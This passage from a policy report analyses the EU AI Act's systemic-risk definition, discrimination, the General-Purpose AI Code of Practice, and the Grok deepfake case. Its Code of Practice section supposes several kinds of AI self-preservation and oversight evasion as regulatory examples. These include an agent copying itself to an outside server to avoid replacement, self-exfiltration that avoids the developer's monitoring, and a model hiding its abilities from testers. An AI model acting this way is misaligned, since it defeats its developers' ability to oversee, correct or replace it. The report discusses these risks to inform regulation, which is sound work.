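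The claim looks wrong for some harms to privacy. A government might have recorded every phone call in a city but have too few officials to listen to them. A model that could transcribe 10 million conversations a day, identify the speakers and pick out the government's critics would remove that obstacle, while an older model that kept confusing the speakers would not. The danger comes directly from what the newer model can do, as it does with cyberattacks.

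### Evidence that advanced models add discrimination

Hacker and colleagues reviewed research on bias and model size and found mixed results. Some researchers found that training on human or AI feedback reduced explicit bias in larger models. A comparison of many models found that bias depended on the model and the context, and that larger models were not reliably fairer. Implicit bias seemed to increase with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. A model with implicit bias may reject a stereotype when asked about it directly but still associate men with management and women with office work.

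CDT Europe cites a study of prejudice against African-American English in language models. In the study, larger models understood the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. This is the dispute's best example of discrimination that may grow with capability. However, the study tested models that are now several generations old, and developers may since have reduced the problem or made it harder to detect.

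Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, mainly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. Whether wider use adds harm depends on what the model replaces. In an invented example, an older model screens 1 million applications a year from qualified women and wrongly rejects 3% of them because of their sex. A newer model wrongly rejects only 2%, but it is good enough that employers use it for 10 million such applications, including 9 million that human recruiters used to screen.

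| Recruiters' rate of wrongful rejection | Women wrongly rejected before | Women wrongly rejected after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 390,000 | 200,000 | Down by almost half |
| 1% | 120,000 | 200,000 | Up by two-thirds |

The newer model is less biased than the older one in both rows. In the second row, it still adds 80,000 wrongful rejections because it replaced people who were less biased than it is.

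To apply the added-risk test properly, a provider would need three kinds of evidence:

- **Bias:** results from the same tests on older and newer models, including indirect tests in tasks such as hiring and lending.
- **Use:** how many decisions the newer model affects, and who or what made those decisions before.
- **Cause:** whether customers adopted it because of its new capabilities or for another reason, such as a lower price.

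The provider can run the bias tests itself, but it would need its customers' help with the rest. It would also have to decide how large an increase is "significant", which the Act doesn't specify.

The test can also exclude risks. Hacker and colleagues applied it to false statements generated by AI, which can damage a person's reputation. In one study, the rate of false statements fell from 40% with GPT-3.5 to 29% with GPT-4. Advanced models might still do more harm if their mistakes are more convincing, but Hacker and colleagues saw only a "narrow road" to treating this as a systemic risk under the Act.

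The third draft handled the uncertainty badly, because a provider could hardly know whether discrimination met the "specific to" condition without first comparing models. CDT Europe warned that the condition would encourage providers to avoid the question. It would have been better to start with a brief comparison for every model and require fuller tests only where the newer model seemed to add harm.

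### Gaps in the other laws

CDT Europe went through the laws that the chairs had named and found a gap in each:

| Law | What it offers | Gap, according to CDT Europe |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, risk management for high-risk systems | The system's developer must consider risks to rights | Covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information |
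| AI Act, fundamental rights impact assessment | Some users must assess effects on rights | Leaves out most private companies |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Limits the use of personal data | Authorities must decide case by case whether it applies to a given model |
| DSA | Very large platforms must assess risks to rights | Applies only if the model's provider also runs such a platform or search engine |
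| Digital Markets Act | Limits the market power of gatekeepers | Contains no duty to assess risks to rights |

A recruitment company might find that the model behind its software ranks women too low. It could add checks or adjust the scores, but it couldn't retrain the model. The third draft also let the model's provider withhold its bias detection methods from companies like this one. CDT Europe slightly overstates the gap, because choosing a different model is also a design decision. But switching helps only if a fairer model is available and the company can identify it.

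Even if other laws fully covered harm to fundamental rights, that wouldn't settle whether such harm counts as systemic risk. Article 3(65) has no exception for risks that another law covers. Attacking a hospital's computers and building a biological weapon are already crimes, yet both dangers are on the mandatory list. In their joint letter, CDT Europe and 15 other participants similarly argued that model providers must assess systemic risks whatever duties other companies have.

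### Ten employers and one model

Much of the dispute concerns how biased a model is, but a shared model can also change who bears the mistakes. Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is:

0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001, or about 1 in 10 million

If all ten employers use one model and it makes the same errors for each of them, the chance is 20%. The table shows what would happen to 1 million qualified people who each applied to all ten.

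| How the employers decide | Chance of rejection by all ten | People rejected by all ten | Total wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten independently | About 1 in 10 million | Probably none | 2 million |
| Five share a model | 1 in 15,625 | 64 | 2 million |
| Nine share a model | 4% | 40,000 | 2 million |
| All ten share a model | 20% | 200,000 | 2 million |

The last column stays the same, so an auditor who examined the employers one at a time would find nothing unusual about the shared model. The harm appears only when someone follows the same applicants from one employer to the next. A single employer with its own method would give 160,000 of the 200,000 excluded people an interview or a job offer.

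Computer scientists call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows only one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models it mathematically and concludes that it carries risks even when no sudden shock makes the shared algorithm fail. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that the same people will receive bad outcomes more often when systems share training data or a foundation model. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes a shared system as a bottleneck that can shut a person out of many opportunities at once. It also cites Creel and Hellman's argument that such exclusion is unfair at scale even if the system is accurate overall.

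### Repeated rejection in real applications

The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. A single company, pymetrics, had screened them all by scoring applicants' results in online games. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten. By a rough calculation, the figure would have been about 0.02% if each decision had been independent and had the average rejection rate of 42%.

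Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every employer about as often as they would be if employers decided independently. The comparison exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor, because the researchers designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally attractive. Real applicants differ, and ten independent employers might all reject a plainly unsuitable one. The pymetrics data also don't show who was qualified, so we can't tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

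The models also did not all make identical decisions. Pymetrics usually trained a separate model for each client, though it reused the same game results for up to 330 days. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant passed at least 52. The real labour market was therefore far from the case in the last row of the table. But applicants needed about 25 applications to reduce their chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

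The study also shows how an average can hide discrimination. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is about 0.9, and American regulators may investigate when it is below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in about 11% of positions. A provider that tested a general-purpose model only for its average bias could miss discrimination in the same way.

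This evidence helps both sides of the dispute over Article 3(65). It suggests that collective harm is real and companies' separate checks can miss it. But pymetrics built specialised models years before today's general-purpose ones. If a set of online games can cause repeated rejection, the danger doesn't depend on the most advanced capabilities. Rights-focused critics would also have to show that advanced models make it significantly worse, for example because employers who once used different software now build on the same few models.

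### Whether more people lose out

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics exaggerate the danger of employers sharing an algorithm. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, a shared algorithm changes who is left without one, but the number is still ten. A candidate the algorithm ranks second may lose the first job to someone else, but is then first on the next employer's list.

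The 200,000 excluded people in the earlier example seem to be an additional loss only because the example doesn't limit the number of jobs. If the number is fixed, other applicants get the jobs they miss. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a shared algorithm doesn't always make it more likely that a whole ethnic group or sex loses out. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, sharing one guarantees that the group it ranks last loses out. If none is that biased, sharing one prevents such a result, whereas a mixture could still produce it by chance. One algorithm may also be easier to check and correct than 90 different ones.

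Their argument weakens the claim that shared models leave more people unemployed, but it matters a good deal whether the same people are unemployed each year. Suppose the 90 jobs open again every year for five years. One unchanging algorithm could leave the same ten people unemployed throughout, while varied algorithms might leave 50 people unemployed for one year each. The total is 50 years of unemployment in both cases, but five years out of work can do much more than five times the damage of one. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on how long-term unemployment uses up people's savings and harms their health.

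The assumption of a fixed number also fits some decisions better than others. Everyone who meets the conditions for a disability pension should receive one, and states don't usually cap the number. If every office uses a model that misreads the same medical condition, more eligible people go without, and nobody else gains a pension in their place.

### Whether rights can be managed as risks

Some people who want companies to protect rights would still object to calling discrimination a risk. On their view, a right limits what others may do to a person, whatever the benefits. If a bank refuses a man a loan because of his ethnicity, it has wronged him, even if its model treats 98% of customers fairly. But companies usually try to reduce a risk to an acceptable level, so putting discrimination on the Code's list could encourage them to decide how much of it to accept.

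Several legal papers share part of this worry. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that officials will have to balance every measure protecting rights other than privacy against the free movement of AI systems. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) notes that a risk-based law can give some rights more weight than others, and can either allow or rule out compromises on them. Classifying harm to a right as a risk therefore doesn't determine how firmly the law protects that right.

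Courts already weigh most rights against other interests. Under Article 52 of the Charter, a law may limit a right if the limit is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. For instance, police may search a home with good reason, although this interferes with private life. A few protections, such as the ban on torture, allow no exceptions. The objection is therefore strongest for these protections and for the essence of other rights.

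A risk-based law can also contain firm limits. According to *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the AI Act places systems in higher risk categories the more they threaten fundamental rights, and bans those in the top category. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* proposes weighing the harm a system could do to rights against the legitimate purpose it serves before considering regulatory measures. It gives emotion recognition at work as an example of a use that the Act prohibits because the risk to rights is excessive.

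*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) suggests a method similar to legal reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until a stronger reason defeats it. A state agency might justify facial recognition on public safety grounds, but evidence that the system targets minorities could defeat that justification. The agency wouldn't have to measure safety and equality in the same unit, though someone would still have to decide how much discrimination would defeat the safety justification.

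Measuring violations is also different from permitting them. A prison inspector can count assaults by guards and visit the worst prison first without implying that any assault is acceptable. A provider can likewise estimate how many people its model might treat unfairly and fix the worst problems first. Rights groups evidently saw some value in this, since they asked for discrimination to be on the mandatory list. CDT Europe particularly wanted the rule that made providers define an unacceptable level for each listed risk, because it could act as a red line.

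But a red line based on total harm could still allow harm to a minority to increase. Suppose an update reduces a hiring model's wrongful rejections from 200,000 to 150,000 a year but raises those of Roma applicants from 2,000 to 6,000. A provider that looked only at the total would record an improvement, while one that treated equality as a limit would have to investigate and correct the increase before releasing the update.

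## How the final Code treats the two groups of risks

The third draft had put discrimination, privacy and election interference on a secondary list of risks. The final Code dropped that list and gave signatories two routes for identifying a model's systemic risks. In the first, they consider a wide range of possible harms, including harm to fundamental rights, and decide for themselves which are systemic. In the second, they include the four specified systemic risks regardless of their own judgement. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way for providers to show compliance.

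### Two routes to the list

Measure 2.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains both routes. The first has three steps:

1. The provider lists risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic".
2. It examines the nature and sources of each one.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks from this model.

Appendix 1.1 lists five types of risk for the first step: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These are the interests that Article 3(65) of the AI Act protects. The appendix also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

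The same examples include major accidents, critical infrastructure and the concentration of power, so the two routes don't neatly separate fundamental rights from catastrophic risk. Many people who worry about advanced AI would consider it a catastrophe if a small group used AI to seize control of a country. Yet this risk would fall under the first route, alongside discrimination, unless the group relied on something like cyberattacks or mass manipulation.

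Providers must also take into account relevant information that the AI Office or the panel of independent scientists sends them or publishes. If the AI Office published a study of bias in hiring models, a signatory would have to consider it when drawing up its list.

For the second step, Appendix 1.2 describes the nature of a systemic risk. Three characteristics are essential, all from Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. Six further characteristics contribute to the assessment. Four, such as speed and irreversibility, were already in the third draft. The other two are that the risk grows with the model's capabilities and with the model's reach.

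Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk. These include a model's propensity for discriminatory bias, capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", and the number of people and businesses using the model.

### Large-scale discrimination on the first route

Suppose a provider expects 3,000 European employers to use its new model to sort job applications. In early tests, the model rates CVs with common Roma surnames slightly lower than otherwise identical ones.

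The provider's first list only has to include risks that could be systemic, so the provider could leave discrimination off it. That omission would be hard to defend, because the appendix names non-discrimination and the provider's own tests have found bias.

The provider has a better chance at the second step. All three essential characteristics must be present, so it needs to show only that one is missing. As under the third draft, it could argue that older models have the same bias, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Wide reach and lasting harm would not make up for this, because they are only contributing characteristics.

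The Code also gives the provider another argument, because it treats growth with capabilities as a contributing characteristic, separate from the essential requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider could infer that being greater in more advanced models isn't enough for a risk to meet the essential requirement. This would conflict with the reading of Article 3(65) that Hacker and colleagues think fits the law best. It would also cast doubt on whether cyber offence meets the requirement, but cyber offence is a specified risk, so providers never have to apply the test to it.

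The provider decides at the third step. If it drops discrimination, it doesn't have to write scenarios, test the model for bias, set a limit or reduce the harm under this part of the Code. Outside evaluators don't have to examine the bias either, which civil-society groups had feared after reading the third draft.

The AI Office can still question the decision. In its report on the model, the provider must describe how it looked for risks of all five types. The Code doesn't expressly require a reason for each risk the provider rejected, but signatories must keep track of their key decisions and produce the evidence if the AI Office asks.

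### Loss of control on the second route

A provider cannot use any of these arguments for loss of control. Even if it is convinced that its model is far too weak to escape human control, it must treat loss of control as an identified risk and analyse it. Because the Code makes scrutiny proportionate to the risk, a short assessment might be enough for a weak model.

Measure 2.2 requires the provider to develop scenarios for every risk it has identified. For loss of control, it might describe how an AI agent helping to develop the company's next model copies itself to an outside server to avoid being replaced. If the provider has kept discrimination on its list of risks, it might describe how a small bias in the model leads thousands of employers to reject the same applicants.

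The provider then analyses each risk in five ways, which can overlap:

- **Background information:** it reviews research and past incidents, and may interview experts or consult vulnerable groups.
- **Model evaluations:** it tests what the model can do and tends to do, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.
- **Risk modelling:** it works out how the model could lead to the harm.
- **Estimation:** it judges probability and severity, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
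- **Monitoring:** it collects evidence after release, for example from users' complaints.

These methods can be applied to both kinds of harm. Consulting vulnerable groups is particularly useful for discrimination, while for loss of control testers more importantly need to minimise the chance that a model deliberately hides its abilities. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

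Independent evaluators must also test the model for each identified risk, with two exceptions. The first applies when a provider searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none. The second applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on that risk. To qualify, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The provider must also have no reason to expect a materially different scenario or a materially greater risk. A model that advances the frontier will rarely meet these conditions, but under the exceptions providers can sometimes skip independent testing even for loss of control.

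### Who decides what is acceptable

Under Commitment 4, the provider sets criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable. These normally include risk tiers, which are measurable levels defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. For loss of control, a provider might define these:

- **Tier 1:** the model can copy its files to another server if testers explain every step.
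- **Tier 2:** it can do this without help.
- **Tier 3:** it can also do it without triggering the developer's monitoring.

The provider must describe in advance the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It must also allow a safety margin. For example, if a model copied itself without help in only one of 20 tests, the provider might already treat it as tier 2, because the testers may not have found its full abilities.

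The Code always requires tiers for the four specified risks. For every other identified risk, tiers are the default, but the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Discrimination is an obvious candidate for different criteria, because tiers have to refer to capabilities and the Code classes bias as a propensity. The provider could instead require that a model give nearly the same score to CVs that differ only in the applicant's ethnic group. This might protect applicants better than a tier would, but the provider would no longer have to forecast how the risk will develop.

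The table compares the two risks at the points where the provider has some discretion.

| Step | Large-scale discrimination | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Listing possible risks | Provider may leave it out if it could not be systemic | Always included |
| Checking the risk's nature | Provider may drop it if an essential characteristic is missing | No opportunity to drop it |
| Outside evaluation | Required if still on the list, with two exceptions | Required, with the same two exceptions |
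| Acceptance criteria | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable | Tiers |
| Decision to proceed | Provider may judge the risk acceptable | Provider may judge the risk acceptable |

The provider may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges each identified risk and the overall systemic risk acceptable. The Code doesn't explain how to combine a risk of unfair hiring with a risk of losing control of a model. If the provider earlier dropped discrimination from the list of risks, the overall risk doesn't include it.

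When a risk is unacceptable, the provider must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The provider could retrain a biased model or give recruitment companies tools to correct its scores. To address the risk of loss of control, it could isolate the model from outside networks or monitor its reasoning.

Because providers set their own criteria, a signatory can follow every step and still release a model that others would consider too dangerous. CSET points out that fixing the criteria in advance at least prevents a company from relaxing them just before a launch. This protection is limited because a company can revise its safety framework as long as it records and explains the changes and sends them to the AI Office. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that giving providers so much discretion could dilute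 the constraints on AI agents.

### Reports to the AI Office and the public

The provider must give the AI Office its report on the model by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days after that date. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to describe how the provider identified them. The AI Office might therefore not learn why a provider dropped discrimination from its list of risks until employers were already using the model.

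A provider must normally repeat the full assessment and update its report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. Each time, it considers discrimination under the first route again, and it may reach a different conclusion if new evidence has appeared.

The public sees much less because, as in the third draft, signatories publish information only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can publish summaries and remove sensitive commercial information. Outside researchers may therefore never find out that a provider considered whether discrimination was a systemic risk and decided it was not.

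### Deadlines for serious incidents

Signatories must also report serious incidents in which their model was directly or indirectly involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the incident is enough to require a report. The deadline for the first report runs from the day the provider learns of the model's involvement.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
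| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's removal of its own weights (the learned values that make it work) | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Updates follow at least every four weeks until the provider has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

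Urgency is a more likely explanation for the order of the deadlines than the seriousness of the harms, because a data theft that injures nobody has a shorter deadline than a death. Thieves can make more copies of a stolen model every day, and a failure in one power grid can spread to others, so early action by the authorities could prevent further damage. The Code doesn't give a reason for the order, and much of it comes from existing law. Article 73 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for incidents with high-risk AI systems.

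But Article 73 also applies the two-day deadline to a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The Code has no such category, so a signatory would have 15 days to report illegal discrimination across ten countries, even though the model might be rejecting more people every day.

In another respect, the rules on incidents are stricter about rights than the rules on identifying risks. A provider must report a breach of rights law even if the breach is small, doesn't affect the Union market, and doesn't involve a risk the provider has identified as systemic. A provider that dropped discrimination as a risk on the first route would still have to report a breach involving discrimination, and would have to consider the incident the next time it listed possible risks.

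This depends on the provider learning of the incident. A power company knows when its grid has failed, but a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that a model ranked her, let alone which one. Signatories must make it easier for customers and users to report incidents, and must check sources such as news reports and research. These measures would help most where someone has already discovered that the model is biased.

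### Reactions to the final text

Rights-focused participants disagreed about how much they had gained. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an assessment by a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, welcomed the end of the division between main and secondary risks and concluded that the Code no longer treated risks to fundamental rights as secondary. Hacker and colleagues, however, called the result a compromise, noting that the four specified risks mostly reflect traditional AI safety concerns and hardly mention fundamental rights outside manipulation.

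ALLAI is right that providers now have to consider fundamental rights when they look for risks. But a hierarchy remains, because a provider must treat cyber offence as a systemic risk, while it may conclude that discrimination is not one.

ALLAI's main complaint applied to both groups of risks. It regarded every systemic risk as unacceptable and objected to companies deciding how much risk society should bear. It wanted providers to show what public benefit justified releasing a model despite such a risk. The view that every systemic risk is unacceptable is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which allows models with systemic risk on the market and requires providers to assess and mitigate the risks. The objection to companies setting the limits is stronger, since people outside the company would suffer most of the harm.

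Rights groups also differed over thresholds. CDT Europe wanted providers to define an unacceptable level for each risk as a red line. ALLAI was glad that the final text dropped the "unacceptable risk" threshold, because under earlier drafts a company might have had no reason to act until a model was about to reach it.

In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS called the final Code more balanced than the drafts and praised its clearer, more comprehensive approach to systemic risk. It still thought the private sector's interests had taken priority over civil society's requests for stronger protection of rights, and it wanted a more robust requirement for outside evaluation.

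Members of the European Parliament who had followed the Code closely were also divided, and some both praised and criticised it. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, quotes Brando Benifei as saying that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. Benifei also joined several colleagues in a letter complaining of last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk assessment and mitigation. They asked why Parliament had not seen these changes beforehand when most providers had reportedly received the full text.

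People who focused on the safety of advanced models were generally more satisfied. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs called their chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". They were assessing their own work, but CSET also judged that the chapter went far beyond the industry's existing practices. CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism and cyberterrorism.

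CSET shared the rights groups' disappointment about transparency and said that limited disclosure would significantly reduce public scrutiny. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, identified another gap that affects both groups of risks. The EU whistleblower directive, to which the Code refers, probably wouldn't protect employees in the United States. The Code mentions telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities, but only as examples of a healthy risk culture. An engineer in California who told the AI Office that her company had hidden evidence of bias, or of a model evading its controls, might have little protection under EU law. The chairs also saw the problem and asked the office to set up a dedicated channel for such disclosures, including anonymous ones.

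## When an AI model is built into a large platform

A company can have duties under both laws if it builds a general-purpose model into a very large platform. The clearest case so far is Grok, a chatbot made by xAI and built into the social network X. xAI and X belong to the same group. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and a short instruction, and Grok would edit the photo to show the person undressed or in a sexual pose.

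### What happened on X

Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* dates the scandal over Grok's sexualised deepfakes to January 2026 and lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the people depicted. Jaruszewski's *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026) reported on 7 January that Grok was still making such images. X later blocked Grok from undressing real people, after an international outcry.

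*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which then spread on X. The total number of images is much less certain. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) refers to thousands of nude images, while *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (Newswav, 2026) refers to millions of sexually explicit ones.

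The European Commission opened a DSA investigation in January 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. It could not enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers until 2 August 2026, months after the scandal. In December, Vergnolle discussed only the DSA investigation, though the AI Office may have questioned xAI without announcing it.

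### The presumption in Recital 118

Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to stop the AI Act and the DSA from requiring the same work twice. If a model is built into a very large platform, the DSA's risk duties cover it there. The provider is then presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, "unless significant systemic risks not covered by" the DSA emerge.

The exception would not have applied to Grok's sexualised images, because the DSA's list of risks already includes illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors. The exception is more likely to apply to dangers that have little to do with a platform. Karathanasis (2025), summarised in *AI Act and DSA*, gives misalignment and the facilitation of harmful capabilities as examples that the DSA does not fully address. The recital therefore tends to leave harm to rights on a platform to the DSA and catastrophic risk to the AI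 Act.

It is unclear what a company must do to benefit from the presumption. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata describe it as applying to models that comply with the DSA's duties. But under the recital's wording, it is enough that the DSA covers the model. On that literal reading, xAI could have claimed the presumption even if X had never assessed Grok. The first reading makes more sense, because an assessment that nobody carried out cannot replace another one. Either way, a recital cannot remove the duties in Article 55, and the presumption would not cover Grok where people use it outside X.

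### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026, published as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left this presumption in place but changed who supervises AI systems on large platforms. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone enforces the AI Act for systems that "constitute" a very large platform or search engine, or are part of one. For example, the Commission has designated ChatGPT itself as a search engine, while Grok is part of X.

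The AI Office has exclusive power over the system's provider and over a deployer from the same group. National authorities still supervise an unrelated company that uses such a system in its work.

Under the final law, national authorities can't act in the AI Office's place when it takes no action, although Parliament had wanted them to be able to, as the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. If the AI Office decided not to act over Grok, no national authority could enforce the AI Act against xAI instead.

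Recital 32 of the Omnibus also makes the DSA's risk assessments, safeguards and audits the "first point of entry" for examining an AI system on a very large platform. Officials enforcing the DSA can ask the AI Office for its opinion, and the office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. If both pursue the same conduct, they must ensure that the combined fines are proportionate.

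The same recital limits how they share evidence. Officials can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If X gave the DSA investigators its internal tests of Grok, the AI Office would need X's consent to use them or would have to request them again, even though both teams work for the Commission. The limit protects a company that hands over documents for one purpose from facing a different accusation because of them. It also means the law itself causes some of the duplicated work.

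### The ban on nudification systems

Parliament and the Council used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The Commission had not proposed this ban. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that there was a perceived "lacuna in the law". The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

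Many image generators could produce such material if someone tried hard enough, so the European Parliament and Council did not ban every system with the ability. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- The system is intended to make the prohibited material.
- The system foreseeably and repeatedly makes it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

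The second situation fits Grok as it worked in January. xAI marketed it as a general chatbot, but users needed only a photo and a short prompt to misuse it. Possible safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive accounts. A provider that learns of a way around its safeguards must take reasonable steps to block it.

The ban doesn't cover all the kinds of images that caused the scandal. It leaves out partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, so a system that only put women into bikinis without their consent could remain legal under this rule. The ban also prohibits deployers from using a system to make the banned material, but the AI Act doesn't count people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers. If a teenager uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo for fun, the case therefore falls to criminal law, which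 differs between countries. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* notes that making such deepfakes was not yet a separate offence in Germany, where the government was drafting a bill.

Enforcement will depend partly on the member states, because the AI Office can apply the ban to Grok but national authorities are responsible for most independent apps. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement, The Brussels Times reported. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). It is also consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, as Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026)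 reports.

### A mass harm without frontier capabilities

Apps that undress people in photos became popular in 2017, long before today's most advanced models. Grok made the practice easier and brought it to a huge audience. Users could request an image and spread it on the same service, without a specialist app or photo-editing skills. Hacker and colleagues call the case a "nearly perfect example" of systemic risk that arises when a company integrates a model into a platform.

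This makes it a poor fit for the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Much weaker systems posed the same danger, so the Commission would have to show that any gain in realism or ease of use added significantly to the harm. Neither the DSA nor the new ban requires such proof.

| Legal tool | Could the Commission enforce it in January 2026? | Must the harm be specific to high-impact capabilities? | Does it cover a small independent nudification app? |
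|---|---|---|---|
| DSA risk duties | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | No, only from 2 August 2026 | Yes | No, unless the app's provider also makes such a model |
| Nudification ban | No, only from 2 December 2026 | No | Yes, usually through national authorities |

By early December 2026, neither law's systemic-risk duties had produced a decision on Grok. X had stopped the practice under public pressure, and the main legal change was a ban on a particular use of AI. Lawmakers could write that ban without deciding whether the harm was systemic, because they already knew what it looked like and almost everyone agreed that it was wrong. The same is not true of many other risks to rights.

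The last column of the table matters because much of the harm happens away from large platforms. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, about one in six of the Parliament's women. The count includes members whose names appeared only in search results or on pages promoting nudification tools. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. They concluded that most of the harm was on small sites, often outside the EU, that the DSA's strictest duties do not cover.

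### Whether the DSA could have prevented it

Vergnolle reads the Grok case differently, as a failure to apply a law that already covered it. X had published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". X treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking users' ages and controlling their access to the platform, although children without accounts also need protection when other people upload their photos.

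X might reply that a chatbot is a separate service. In 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata thought that chatbots for individual conversations would in principle fall outside the DSA's platform rules, but that tools embedded in a platform were a harder case. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that X had to assess Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. Vergnolle's argument is stronger, at least for images that Grok made and published on X itself, because Article 34 covers a platform's related systems as well as the platform.

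The risk would also have been easy to find. A tester could have uploaded a colleague's photo, with her permission, and asked Grok to undress her. The DSA rule that the Commission had invoked against TikTok Lite arguably required X to assess the feature before launching it.

It is less certain that a formal assessment would have changed what X did. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and Grok's maker promoted a "spicy" mode for generating videos. A company with these priorities could have included Grok in its report and still rated the risk as low, as X did for child sexual abuse material. The assessment would have helped only if the Commission had read it critically and intervened quickly.

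The Commission has continued to challenge poor risk assessments since the Temu fine. On 3 December 2026, it accused Meta of failing to analyse the risk of scam advertisements properly (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also noted that this risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. People whose images a chatbot has digitally undressed need help sooner than that. The DSA could probably have caught the problem in time, but only if the Commission had supervised much faster than it usually has.

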